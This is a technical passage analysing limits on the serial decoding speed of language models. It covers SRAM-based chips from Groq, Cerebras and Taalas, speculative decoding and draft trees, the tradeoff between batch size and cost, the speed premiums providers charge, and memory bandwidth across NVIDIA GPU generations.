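Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI services, timed the rack on Google's Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion weights. With texts of 100,000 tokens, the rack produced 3,431 tokens per second, about four times the 870 of the next-fastest public service. The test favored the rack, which served one request at a time on a private connection while the other services were also handling other customers. In NVIDIA's own demonstration, the same model reached 10,996 tokens per second.

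At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 µs. Reading 31 GB of weights would take less than 1 µs if all 256 chips read their shares at once. Even allowing for the KV cache and for chips that work in turn, memory bandwidth can't account for most of the time, so doubling it would hardly make the model faster. Shorter delays and better use of the chips could speed it up, and the gap between the two speeds suggests there is room for such improvements. The demonstration may also have used speculative decoding, which would raise the speed without shortening a forward pass.

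Gemma 4 31B's speed of 10,996 tokens per second shows that a useful model can reach 10,000 tokens per second on hardware that NVIDIA already makes. This doesn't refute the limit study, because the smallest model in that study is more than twice as large.

The design's weakness is its limited memory capacity. Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 chips at 8 bits per weight, and a model with two trillion weights would need about 4,000, or 16 racks. NVIDIA therefore combines the racks with Rubin GPUs. One arrangement keeps attention and the KV cache on the GPUs and runs the feed-forward stage on the Groq chips. Long texts then don't use SRAM needed for the weights, but HBM still limits attention, and the two kinds of chip must exchange messages at every layer. Another arrangement uses the Groq chips to run a small model that drafts tokens for a large one on the GPUs. For a model of two trillion weights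 and texts of 400,000 tokens, NVIDIA gives a speedup of three to five times over Rubin alone.

NVIDIA announced the system in March 2026 with a target of up to 1,500 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026). The racks entered full production in August. The cloud company Nebius planned to have the first ones running before the end of the year, according to Avcıoğlu's *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (2026).

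### Cerebras's wafer-scale chip

Manufacturers normally print many chips on a round silicon wafer 300 mm across and then cut them apart. The equipment can print only about 26 by 33 mm at once, which limits the size of a chip. Cerebras found a way to run wires across the gaps between these areas, so that the whole wafer works as one chip (Stratechery, *The Inference Shift*, 2026). Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth, about half the memory and 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100.

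The wafer also shortens exchanges between processors that share a layer, because the results can stay on the silicon. A small model fits on a single wafer, and Cerebras splits larger ones across several. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, uses the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about three trillion weights. At 4 bits per weight it takes up 1.5 TB, so the weights alone fill about 34 wafers.

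If each wafer stores a few consecutive layers, a token crosses 33 links between wafers. According to Network World's *Cerebras reimagines AI cluster design with switchless CS-4 architecture*, each crossing takes as little as 2 µs on Cerebras' newest system, which adds up to 66 µs per token. Chieng gives speeds of 1,000 to over 2,000 tokens per second for models of this size, or about 500 to 1,000 µs per token, so the crossings take only a small part of the time. While one wafer processes a token, the others can work on other requests.

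This is why the WSE-3's slow external link, which critics often mention, matters little for a single request. The chip can send only 150 GB/s to the outside, less than a sixth of what one NVIDIA GPU can, according to 虎嗅网's *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026). But the intermediate results for one token are a few kilobytes, and 16 KB crosses such a link in about 0.1 µs. The slow link is a bigger handicap with large batches and long prompts.

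Speeds on Cerebras' chips vary surprisingly little with model size:

- The newsletter article *Hardwired* gives about 1,900 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B.
- *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay from 2025, cites 1,500 for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.
- GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model from OpenAI, runs at over 1,000, according to *Cerebras*, another newsletter article.
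- GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, runs at up to 750, as Er (2026) reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*.

The 70B model has almost nine times as many weights as the 8B model, but is only about 20 percent slower. On a GPU, where reading the weights takes most of the time, the difference in speed is much larger. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different times and some may include speculative decoding.

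Cerebras introduced its current system, the CS-4, in August 2026. It contains three wafers, each up to twice as fast as the previous generation, according to Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*. The company attributes the gain to new power supplies, cooling and connections. Memory capacity is still 44 GB per wafer, but the company gives a memory bandwidth of 43,000 TB/s, about double the WSE-3's.

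### Why SRAM is a jump rather than a trend

For decades, each new manufacturing process let designers fit more SRAM into the same area, but that has nearly stopped. According to 虎嗅网, SRAM density didn't improve between the 5-nanometer process that Cerebras uses and the 3-nanometer process that followed. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors that have to be closely matched, and smaller transistors vary more, so designers can't shrink the cell as easily as other circuits.

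A GPU maker can add memory by fitting more or taller stacks of HBM. Cerebras can't do the same, because logic and SRAM already cover the entire wafer, and factories won't be switching to larger wafers soon. According to a second *Hot Chips 2026* report from Tom's Hardware, Cerebras instead plans to add memory by stacking DRAM on top of the wafer in the CS-6, two generations from now. Ma and Patterson had already argued that SRAM alone is not enough, since language models soon outgrew the SRAM that Groq and Cerebras could fit on their chips.

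Moving a model from HBM to SRAM multiplies the available bandwidth by hundreds or thousands, but only once. After that, reading from memory takes so little time that more bandwidth hardly increases speed. Further gains have to come from higher clock speeds, shorter delays and better software. The doubling from the CS-3 to the CS-4 shows that such gains are possible, but a company can't keep increasing power and cooling at that rate for long. In a forecast, SRAM should raise serial speed for the models that use it without making the yearly growth rate much higher.

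虎嗅网 describes investment in Cerebras as a bet that distillation will improve enough within a year for models with 120 billion weights to match today's largest ones. If it does, the 44 GB of memory on each wafer could be enough for most customers. But distillation produces a new model, so it would not make the existing one run faster.

### Taalas's wired-in weights

The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggested wiring a model's weights into a chip. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, presented such a chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It runs only Llama 3.1 8B, at 16,960 tokens per second, and uses about 200 watts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).

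The HC1 keeps the weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. *Hardwired* reports that a single transistor both stores four bits and multiplies by them. The weights never travel to an arithmetic unit, so the chip reads only the KV cache from memory, which it keeps in a small amount of SRAM.

At 16,960 tokens per second, a token takes 59 µs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each layer takes about 1.8 µs, less than a single all-reduce takes on GPUs. This time is spent on arithmetic and on passing signals through one layer after another, and does not depend on memory bandwidth.

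The HC1's speed advantage depends on what it is compared with. Nexithon Technologies puts it at 48 times the speed of NVIDIA's GPUs, and *Hardwired* puts it at 74 times the speed of an H200. The HC1 is 24 times as fast as the eight H200s described earlier, which ran the same model at 699 tokens per second with 8-bit weights and software written for low delay. It is also about nine times as fast as Cerebras' chip.

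Not all of this gain counts as running the same model faster. If the HC1 stores only four bits per weight, it runs a slightly different model, because by the estimate mentioned earlier, a model needs five to six bits per weight to keep its output distribution nearly intact. A later chip could store more bits per weight, but would need more area.

Chip area limits this design. The 8 billion weights fill an 815-square-millimeter chip, close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print. At the same density, Llama 3 405B would need about 50 chips and Kimi K3 about 375. Mixture-of-experts models fit the design badly, because every expert needs its own circuits and most of them are idle for any given token. According to etn.se's *Hårdkodad AI med galen prestanda*, Taalas planned a chip for 20 billion weights as its next step, and a way to spread a model over several cards. If larger models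 also took 1.8 µs per layer, one with 80 layers would reach almost 7,000 tokens per second, not counting delays between chips. Wider layers would probably take longer.

AMD announced on August 6, 2026 that it would buy Taalas, and expected to complete the purchase in the fourth quarter.

Wiring the weights into the chip makes the model faster but prevents almost every later change to it. The SRAM has room for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behavior, so some fine-tuning remains possible. Larger changes require a new chip. Taalas lowers the cost of a new chip by changing only the metal layers, the wiring on top of the transistors, and etn.se reports that going from a model to a finished design takes two months. An operator with ordinary chips can load corrected weights as soon as they are ready, but one with wired-in weights has to wait for new chips or make do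 with adapters and filters outside the model.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how long people want to use the same model. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a chip with a leading model built in could be out of date soon after it reaches customers. A company that uses a small model for an unchanging task, such as transcribing calls or sorting documents, may be happy to keep it for years. The model would run very fast from the start, but later hardware would speed it up only if the company had it built into a new chip.

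## Turning spare arithmetic into speed by guessing ahead

When a chip decodes for a single user, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Speculative decoding uses some of this idle capacity to get several tokens from one forward pass, without changing the model or the distribution of its outputs. It is the main way that faster arithmetic, rather than faster memory, can raise the serial speed of a fixed model.

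Leviathan and colleagues published the method in late 2022 and measured speedups of 2 to 3 times on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights. A few months later, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) presented DeepMind's independent version, which made the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla 2 to 2.5 times as fast.

### Draft, check, accept or reject

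A drafter, often a much smaller language model, proposes a few tokens, say four. The fixed model then processes the last token of the text so far and all four drafted tokens in one forward pass. It can do this because the tokens are already available, as they are in a prompt. The pass gives the fixed model's own probabilities for the token at each of five positions, the four drafted ones and the next one after them.

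The program goes through the draft from left to right. If the drafter gave token x the probability q(x) and the fixed model gives it p(x), the program accepts x with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

At the first rejection, it discards that token and all later ones, then draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If it accepts all four tokens, it draws a fifth from the fixed model's probabilities. Each pass therefore yields one to five tokens.

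Suppose the text is "The bank raised its", and the two models give these probabilities:

| Next token | Drafter, q | Fixed model, p | Proposed and accepted | Added by replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rates | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| fees | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The drafter proposes "rates" too often, so the program rejects a quarter of those proposals and writes "fees" instead. The last two columns add up to the fixed model's probabilities. They always do, because the chance of proposing and accepting x is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which is the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and the replacement step adds the rest of p(x). A bad drafter therefore wastes time but doesn't change the distribution of the output.

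Rounding still causes small differences in practice. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same chat prompts through Llama 3.1 8B at six batch sizes. The average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens without speculation and from 675 to 750 with it, and speculation didn't consistently make answers longer or shorter.

### Why checking costs so little

An H100 takes 4.8 ms to read the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and about 0.016 ms to do the arithmetic for each token. Checking five positions instead of one adds 0.06 ms of arithmetic, which the chip can do while it reads the weights. Unlike separate requests in a batch, the drafted tokens also share one read of the KV cache, because they belong to the same text.

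If the model is split across several chips, a pass over five tokens needs no more all-reduces than a pass over one. The messages are longer, but still short enough that the extra length adds little time. Speculation therefore spreads both the memory reads and the communication delays between chips over several tokens.

### The ceiling

Let a be the acceptance rate, the chance that the program accepts a drafted token if it has accepted all those before it, and let g be the number of drafted tokens. A pass always yields one token, yields a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. If a is the same at every position, the expected number of tokens per pass is

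1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1))/(1 − a).

| Acceptance rate | g = 2 | g = 4 | g = 8 | g = 16 | No limit on g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.96 | 2.31 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 3.36 | 4.33 | 4.89 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 4.10 | 6.13 | 8.33 | 10 |

At an acceptance rate of 0.8, drafting four tokens yields an average of 3.36 tokens per pass. More computing power cannot raise this above 5 unless the drafter improves. Raising the acceptance rate to 0.9 doubles this limit to 10.

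Drafting also takes time. If the drafter proposes g tokens per pass and each takes a fraction c of the time of a normal forward pass, the speedup is the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + gc. Liu and colleagues drafted three tokens at a time for two models solving school math problems. For Llama 3 70B with a 1-billion-weight drafter, c was 0.125 and the acceptance rate was 75 percent, so the formula gives a speedup of 2.0 times. For Qwen3-8B with a 0.6-billion-weight drafter, the acceptance rate was higher, at 81 percent, but c was about 0.375, so the speedup is only 1.4 times.

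Current chips can do far more arithmetic than checking a short draft requires. Checking five positions for one user takes less than 2 percent of the arithmetic an H100 can do while it reads the weights, so a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would not noticeably speed up this user's request. It would help an operator who serves many requests at once or checks many alternative drafts.

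### Draft trees

A drafter can propose several continuations at each point, forming a tree of tokens. The fixed model checks the whole tree in one pass, with each token attending only to its own ancestors. If the program rejects "rates", it may still accept "fees" on another branch and continue from there.

A tree can exceed the ceiling for a single chain, but only slowly. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light*, analyzed an ideal drafter that takes no time and knows the fixed model's probabilities exactly. If a pass can check P tokens, the best tree yields about

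ln(P)/μ

tokens per pass for large P, where μ is the average entropy of the next token, a measure of how uncertain it is. They measured an average of 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B over five kinds of task. This is the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens, so the tree roughly doubles in size with every level, and each doubling of P adds about one token per pass. Going from 60 to 120 checked tokens would raise the yield from about 6 to 7, or 17 percent. As an exponent that is a little over 0.2, and it falls with each further doubling.

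Llama 3.3 70B had an entropy of only 0.15, so the limit for larger models may be much higher. The derivation assumes the uncertainty at each position is independent of the preceding text, which Pankratov and Alistarh concede is unrealistic. They estimate that EAGLE-3, one of the best-known drafters, loses about a factor of two to wrong guesses.

P also depends on the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth. That ratio has shown no clear trend for 16-bit models since the H100, so newer chips haven't reduced the relative time needed to check larger trees.

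Measured gains from trees are modest. Liu and colleagues compared a chain of 3 drafted tokens with a tree of 21 that was also three levels deep. For a single request, the tree raised the speedup from 1.81 to 2.03 times on Llama 3 70B and from 1.65 to 1.85 times on Qwen3-8B. At a batch size of 64, the tree made both models slower than plain decoding.

### Better drafters for the same model

EAGLE-3 is a small extra network that reads the fixed model's internal results and predicts the next tokens from them. It needs little memory, and developers can train it after that model is finished. With multi-token prediction, developers build a similar network into the model itself and train the two together.

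Built-in drafters usually predict the first token well and later ones poorly. In GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion weights, Liu and colleagues found acceptance rates of 0.92, 0.68 and 0.38 at the first three positions on hard science questions. The speedup was 1.3 to 1.8 times. The released model has only one prediction module, trained mainly to predict the first token, and the program reuses it for later tokens. To reduce this problem, the developers of its successor trained three prediction layers with shared weights. *GLM-5* (2026) gives an average of 2.76 tokens per pass on a private set of prompts, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

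The best evidence from a live service comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its V4 models previously drafted only one token at a time, because longer drafts of fixed length reduced throughput when the service was busy. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, a drafter that proposes five tokens and estimates how likely each one is to be accepted. A scheduler sets how many to check, typically four to six positions per request at moderate load and fewer at busy times. At the same total throughput, individual users got tokens 57 to 85 percent faster.

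The output distribution shifts if the scheduler's decision to check a token depends on which token it is. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by using estimates made two steps earlier to set the number of checks.

DeepSeek made the switch two weeks after it released the preview versions of V4, and it kept the main model's weights frozen while training the new drafter. So a fixed model can become much faster without new chips, and forecasters shouldn't credit this kind of gain to hardware.

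More hardware can also hide the time spent drafting. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) runs the drafter on separate GPUs. While the main model checks one draft, the drafter predicts the likely outcomes of the check and prepares the next draft for each. In tests that included Llama 3.1 70B, this was on average almost five times as fast as plain decoding, and about 30 percent faster than the best earlier methods. Extra drafting GPUs can prepare for more outcomes, but they can save no more than the time spent drafting.

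### Large batches

Large batches use up the idle arithmetic that speculation depends on. *AgentSpec* and *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*, both from the second half of 2026, found much steeper losses than Liu and colleagues did:

| Source | Model and drafter | Task | Speedup for one request | Speedup in a larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, EAGLE | Chat | 1.96 | 1.72 (batch of 32) |
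| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, EAGLE | Math | 1.73 | 1.21 (batch of 128) |
| *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* | Llama, EAGLE-3.1 | Math | 2.05 | 1.12 (batch of 16) |
| *AgentSpec* | Qwen3-8B, EAGLE-3 | Coding agent | over 2.5 | below 1 (batches over 32) |

Draft length explains some of the difference. Liu and colleagues drafted three tokens per request. The third row uses a budget of 48, so with a batch of 16 the model must check nearly 800 tokens per pass, well above the critical batch size of any GPU in the earlier tables.

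The batch size in a live service depends on how many requests arrive per second and how long each one takes. Operators don't set it directly, as Kong (2026) points out in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*. When the service gets busy, the batch grows and the gain from guessing ahead shrinks.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Checking also requires reading more weights in mixture-of-experts models, because each drafted token can need different experts. Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, uses two of its eight experts per layer for each token. If experts were chosen at random, a pass with seven drafted tokens would read more than seven experts per layer, about 3.5 times as many as plain decoding. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) measured a lower figure of about three times on math problems, because neighboring tokens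 often share experts.

In *The Limits of Speculation*, Amankulov and Mamatin (2026) timed more than 900,000 passes of a 30-billion-weight coding model on an A100. The number of different experts used in a pass predicted the checking time better than anything else they measured. Even a scheduler given the correct text in advance would often choose short drafts, because checking unlikely tokens took more time than it saved.

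Software can make this worse. Lan (2026), in *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found that three common programs for running models on personal computers reread an expert for every token that uses it, even within one pass. In one test on an Apple chip, plain decoding was fastest for 33 of 37 prompts. Reading each expert only once saved bytes but used the memory less efficiently, so it helped only from five to eight tokens per pass, or not at all. Data-center software may do better.

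The problem eases at moderate batch sizes because the batch already uses nearly all the experts. This may be one reason DeepSeek's V4 models, which are mixtures of experts, gained so much in a busy service.

### Long texts and unpredictable ones

Long texts slow down a separate draft model because it has to read its own KV cache at every drafting step. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B uses 144 KB of cache per token and its 0.6-billion-weight drafter uses another 112 KB. A drafting step reads about 7 percent as many bytes as a pass of the main model when the text is short, and about 41 percent as many at 100,000 tokens. EAGLE-3 largely avoids this problem because it has only one layer and adds 4 KB per token.

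Checking can get more expensive too, because models with a compressed cache, such as DeepSeek-V3, have less idle arithmetic capacity on long texts.

Long answers can also be easier to predict, because a model that reasons at length repeats its variables, equations and phrases. When Qwen3-8B answered science questions, Liu and colleagues found that EAGLE-3's drafts would yield 2.1 to 2.5 tokens per pass in the shortest answers and up to 5.7 in the longest. Even a program that only copies phrases from earlier in the text made the model 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on reasoning tasks.

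The speedup also depends on the type of task. When drafting seven tokens at a time for the small model Qwen3-4B, Cheng and colleagues' drafter averaged 5.57 tokens per pass on math, 5.12 on code and 3.49 on chat. A speedup figure therefore means little without the task and the batch size.

### Methods that need a different model

Diffusion language models need specially trained weights, so an operator can't switch an existing model to diffusion and keep its output distribution. A diffusion model can still serve as the drafter, because the fixed model checks every token. DSpark's drafter builds on a diffusion model.

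Some methods that look like speculative decoding change the model's outputs. Amankulov and Mamatin mention MoE-Spec, which limits how many experts a checking pass may use. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests letting easy tokens leave the model before the last layer, and running several short chains of reasoning in parallel and keeping the best. Running several chains needs no new weights, but picking the best of several answers gives a different distribution from drawing one.

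## The price of speed and measurements across hardware generations

Chips, links and decoding methods limit how fast a fixed model can run, but the operator decides how much of that speed a customer gets. When chips get cheaper, an operator can cut prices or keep the savings, which leaves serial speed unchanged, or use more chip time on each token so that tokens arrive sooner.

Each chip therefore has a curve of serial speed against cost per token. The operator picks a point on the curve by setting the batch size and the number of chips that share the model.

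### Smaller batches

Reiner Pope, who measured PaLM's speed at Google and now runs the chip startup MatX, explains the choice of batch size by comparing forward passes to scheduled trains (Solmaz, 2026, *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*). A pass starts about every 20 ms and processes every request that is ready, so a new request waits at most about 40 ms for its first token from a pass. The chips cost the same per pass regardless of the number of requests, so a larger batch makes each token cheaper. But the chips must also read one more KV cache for each request, so a larger batch also makes each pass take longer.

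A hypothetical system needs 5 ms to read the weights and 0.05 ms to read each request's cache. With its standard batch of 300 requests, a pass takes 20 ms.

| Batch size | Time per pass (ms) | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Speed relative to standard | Cost per token relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 8 | 125 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 33 | 6.7 | 150 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 | 5.7 | 175 | 3.5 | 6 |
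| 1 | 5.05 | 198 | 4 | 76 |

The first increase in speed is good value, but the last costs far more than it is worth. No customer of this system can get more than 200 tokens per second at any price, because the chips have to read the weights for every token.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Pope's lecture on his podcast, asked whether a provider could also sell a very slow, very cheap mode. Pope answered that it would not be much cheaper, because each request needs its own arithmetic and cache reads, which customers cannot share however large the batch. In the example, even an infinitely large batch would lower the cost per token by only 25 percent. The discounts in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list look similar, at 30 percent for customers who can wait up to two hours for a result and 40 percent for those who can wait eight. Some of that discount is presumably in return for letting OpenAI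 run the work at quiet times.

### More chips

In Erdil's simple model with short texts, reducing the batch below the critical size saves no time, because reading the weights takes as long for one request as for 296. The operator increases speed by splitting the model across more chips, but also pays for the time those chips spend waiting for messages. The table applies his formula to Llama 3 70B on H100s, with a batch of 296 and his rental price of $2 per hour.

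| H100s | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens | Cost relative to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (with enough memory) | 24 | $0.08 | 1 |
| 4 | 90 | $0.08 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 156 | $0.10 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 221 | $0.14 | 1.7 |
| 26 | 236 | $0.21 | 2.6 |

Going from four chips to eight makes the model 1.7 times as fast and raises the cost by 15 percent. Going from 16 to 26 raises the cost by 50 percent but the speed by only 7 percent, to slightly more than Erdil's 234 tokens per second. Erdil derives the rule that, for large models, a token at the top speed costs about three times as much as the cheapest possible token. Adding chips beyond the number that gives the top speed makes the model both slower and more expensive.

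Real prices in 2024 were much higher than those in the table. The fastest service on NVIDIA chips, Fireworks, charged 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second. Erdil nevertheless estimates that providers typically charge less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs. His curves allow for limited demand, which probably explains much of the difference. A server with eight H100s costs $16 an hour, so at 90 cents it breaks even at about 4,900 tokens per second, or about 32 simultaneous requests at that speed, compared with the 296 assumed in the table.

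An operator with few customers therefore can't reach the lowest cost per token, and may as well offer them speed. Pope estimates that a rack of 72 GPUs needs about 2,000 simultaneous requests to run economically, or 128,000 tokens per second. By his figures, that is about a thousandth of the worldwide traffic of Google's Gemini models. Most large services can fill such a rack, but a small company with its own model may not be able to.

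### When throughput is almost free

If messages between chips take up most of the token time, a larger batch costs each customer very little speed. The LIMINAL formula of Davies and colleagues makes this easy to check. For Llama 3 70B on 128 HBM3e chips, with 4,096 tokens of text per request, it gives:

- about 2,010 tokens per second for a single request,
- about 1,860 for each of 32 requests, and
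- about 1,720 for each of 64.

Running 8 percent below top speed raises throughput almost 30-fold on the same chips, and running 14 percent below raises it 55-fold. An operator would need a customer who values speed very highly to justify the last few percent.

The tradeoff is much worse with 128K tokens of text. Going from 1 request to 32 cuts serial speed from about 1,860 to 540 tokens per second and raises throughput only ninefold, because the caches hold almost ten times as many bytes as the weights. The formula is also optimistic because it uses the same exchange time for 32 requests as for one, even though the messages are 32 times as long.

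### What providers charge for speed

Anthropic set the first widely noticed price for speed in early 2026. Its fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 ran the same model up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists $150 per million output tokens, compared with $25 at standard speed.

Speed has since become much cheaper. Anthropic now charges twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed on Claude Opus 5.5. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same terms for the company's most capable public model, at $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens.

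OpenAI's prices moved in the same direction. In March, Discourse's *Service tiers on Open AI providers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's priority tier made GPT-5.4 about 1.5 times as fast for twice the price. OpenAI renamed the tier Fast mode in July and still charges double, but its *Fast mode for API Customers* now advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also sells a faster tier, Ultrafast, which costs six times the standard price for GPT-6 Astra. IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts its speed at up to six times standard through OpenAI's programming interface, and up to eight times standard, or 300 tokens per second, in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

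All these speeds are "up to" figures. Vercel, which passes its customers' requests on to AI providers, lists actual speeds. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page shows 47 tokens per second at the standard price, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page shows 84, or 1.8 times as many, at double the price.

### The exponent that prices imply

Suppose that serial speed grows as the price per token to the power β. An offer of 2.5 times the speed for six times the price then implies

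β = ln 2.5 / ln 6 = 0.51.

| Offer | Speed relative to standard | Price relative to standard | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 | 6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4, priority tier | 1.5 | 2 | 0.58 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode (speeds from Vercel) | 1.8 | 2 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | 2.5 | 2 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, fast mode | 2.5 | 2 | 1.32 |

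With β, we can convert cheaper hardware into speed. If a dollar buys 49 percent more performance each year, as in Epoch AI's recent estimate, an operator can use 49 percent more hardware per token at the same cost. If it spends all of this on speed along the curve of the Opus 4.6 offer, speed grows by a factor of

1.49^0.51 = 1.23,

or 23 percent a year, and doubles in 3.4 years. At the more cautious 30 to 40 percent a year, speed would grow 14 to 19 percent a year.

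These rates are far below what Steinhardt's k² argument implies. If each doubling of cost quadrupled the speed, β would be 2, and six times the price would buy 36 times the speed. Speed could then more than double every year. Even with today's cheaper offers, twice the price buys at most 2.5 times the speed.

### Why the exponent is unreliable

The same calculation gives growth of 69 percent a year with a β of 1.32, and 40 percent with Vercel's speeds. A range from 23 to 69 percent is too wide to be very useful in a forecast, and there are other problems besides the disagreement between offers.

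First, these are prices, not costs. Pope assumes that competition keeps the two close, which seems reasonable for standard service but less so for a premium one. At one point, Anthropic charged $150 per million output tokens for fast mode on Opus 4.7 and $50 on its successor, Opus 4.8. Chip costs didn't fall by two-thirds between the two releases. Anthropic may have found a more efficient setup for the newer model or simply charged less. OpenAI has announced that the price of Ultrafast for its GPT-6.2 models will double on March 1, 2027, from three to six times the standard rate, which is clearly the end of a discount.

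Fast modes also multiply the price of input tokens. Anthropic says the speedup is in output, so the extra charge for input can't reflect only the cost of faster decoding. Pope reads the usual fivefold gap between output and input prices as a sign that decoding is limited by memory. If fast mode halved the efficiency of decoding and left prefill unchanged, that gap should grow to tenfold, but it stays at fivefold.

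Even a perfect measure of cost wouldn't give a constant β, because cost rises more steeply at higher speeds. By OpenAI's advertised figures, Fast mode is 2.5 times as fast as standard for twice the price. Ultrafast is 2.4 times as fast as Fast for three times the price, so β falls from 1.32 to 0.80. In the invented system above, β falls towards zero near 200 tokens per second. The cost of a speedup also depends heavily on the starting point. In that system, caches take up 75 percent of a standard pass, and a 2.5-fold speedup doubles the cost. If caches took up 64 percent, the same speedup would multiply the cost by six. Both of Anthropic's prices could therefore be close to cost, for services that run slightly different batches.

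Price-performance is also the wrong input when memory limits the process. Bandwidth per dollar has grown only about 6 percent a year among top GPUs. With that growth rate and a β of 0.51, the formula would give a speed increase of just 3 percent a year.

The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it treats progress as a price cut on an unchanged chip. New chips also read memory faster, which shifts the whole curve. An operator who replaces H100s with Rubins and keeps the same batch gets more speed without using more chips per customer. The 23 percent is therefore best read as the speed gain that cheaper chips could buy if nothing else about them changed.

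### Why standard speeds stay near 50 tokens per second

Faster memory doesn't automatically make the standard service faster either. Pope assumes that an operator fills the chips' memory with weights and caches to serve as many requests as possible. Each pass then reads the entire memory once, which takes as long as the chip's memory capacity divided by its bandwidth. He estimates that this time has stayed around 20 ms over many generations of HBM, because manufacturers have increased capacity along with bandwidth.

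The table shows the calculation for six NVIDIA chips.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read the whole memory (ms) | Serial speed at that pace (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 | 2.04 | 39 | 26 |
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 24 | 42 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 29 | 34 |
| B200 | 180 | 8.0 | 23 | 44 |
| B300 | 288 | 8.0 | 36 | 28 |
| Rubin | 288 | 19.2 | 15 | 67 |

Between the A100 and Rubin, bandwidth grew by a factor of 9.4, but this speed grew by a factor of only 2.6. From the H100 to the B300, this speed fell by a third even though bandwidth more than doubled.

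The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of chips, and Davies and colleagues' results agree. Their HBM3e chip has 96 GB of memory and reads 4 TB/s, so reading the full memory takes 24 ms, which gives 42 tokens per second. When they filled the memory with requests to Llama 3 70B, each user got 42 or 43 tokens per second on 8, 32 or 128 chips, whether the texts were short or long. Throughput per chip was slightly higher on 128 chips than on 8, and the top speed for a single user was over four times as high, so the larger group gives the operator a much wider choice of speeds.

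Standard speeds of commercial models fit this pattern well. Vercel reports 47 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra, and the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips as up to 14 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies a standard speed of about 54. All three correspond to about 20 ms per token. The agreement may be partly luck, because speculative decoding yields more than one token per pass and operators may also choose speeds based on how fast people read.

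### One model on five generations of chip

For a fixed model, an operator can use a new chip's extra memory bandwidth to serve more requests at once or to serve each one faster. The next table compares these choices for Llama 3 70B on eight chips, with 16-bit weights and 8,192 tokens per request. In the first case, the operator runs as many requests as fit in each new system's memory, and in the second, the operator keeps the batch at 186 requests, the number that fits on eight H100s. The speeds are upper limits because the calculation includes only the time spent reading memory.

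| Chip | Full memory: serial speed (tokens/s) | Full memory: throughput per chip (tokens/s) | Batch of 186: serial speed (tokens/s) | Batch of 186: throughput per chip (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 42 | 970 | 42 | 970 |
| H200 | 34 | 1,570 | 60 | 1,400 |
| B200 | 44 | 2,690 | 100 | 2,330 |
| B300 | 28 | 2,800 | 100 | 2,330 |
| Rubin | 67 | 6,720 | 240 | 5,580 |

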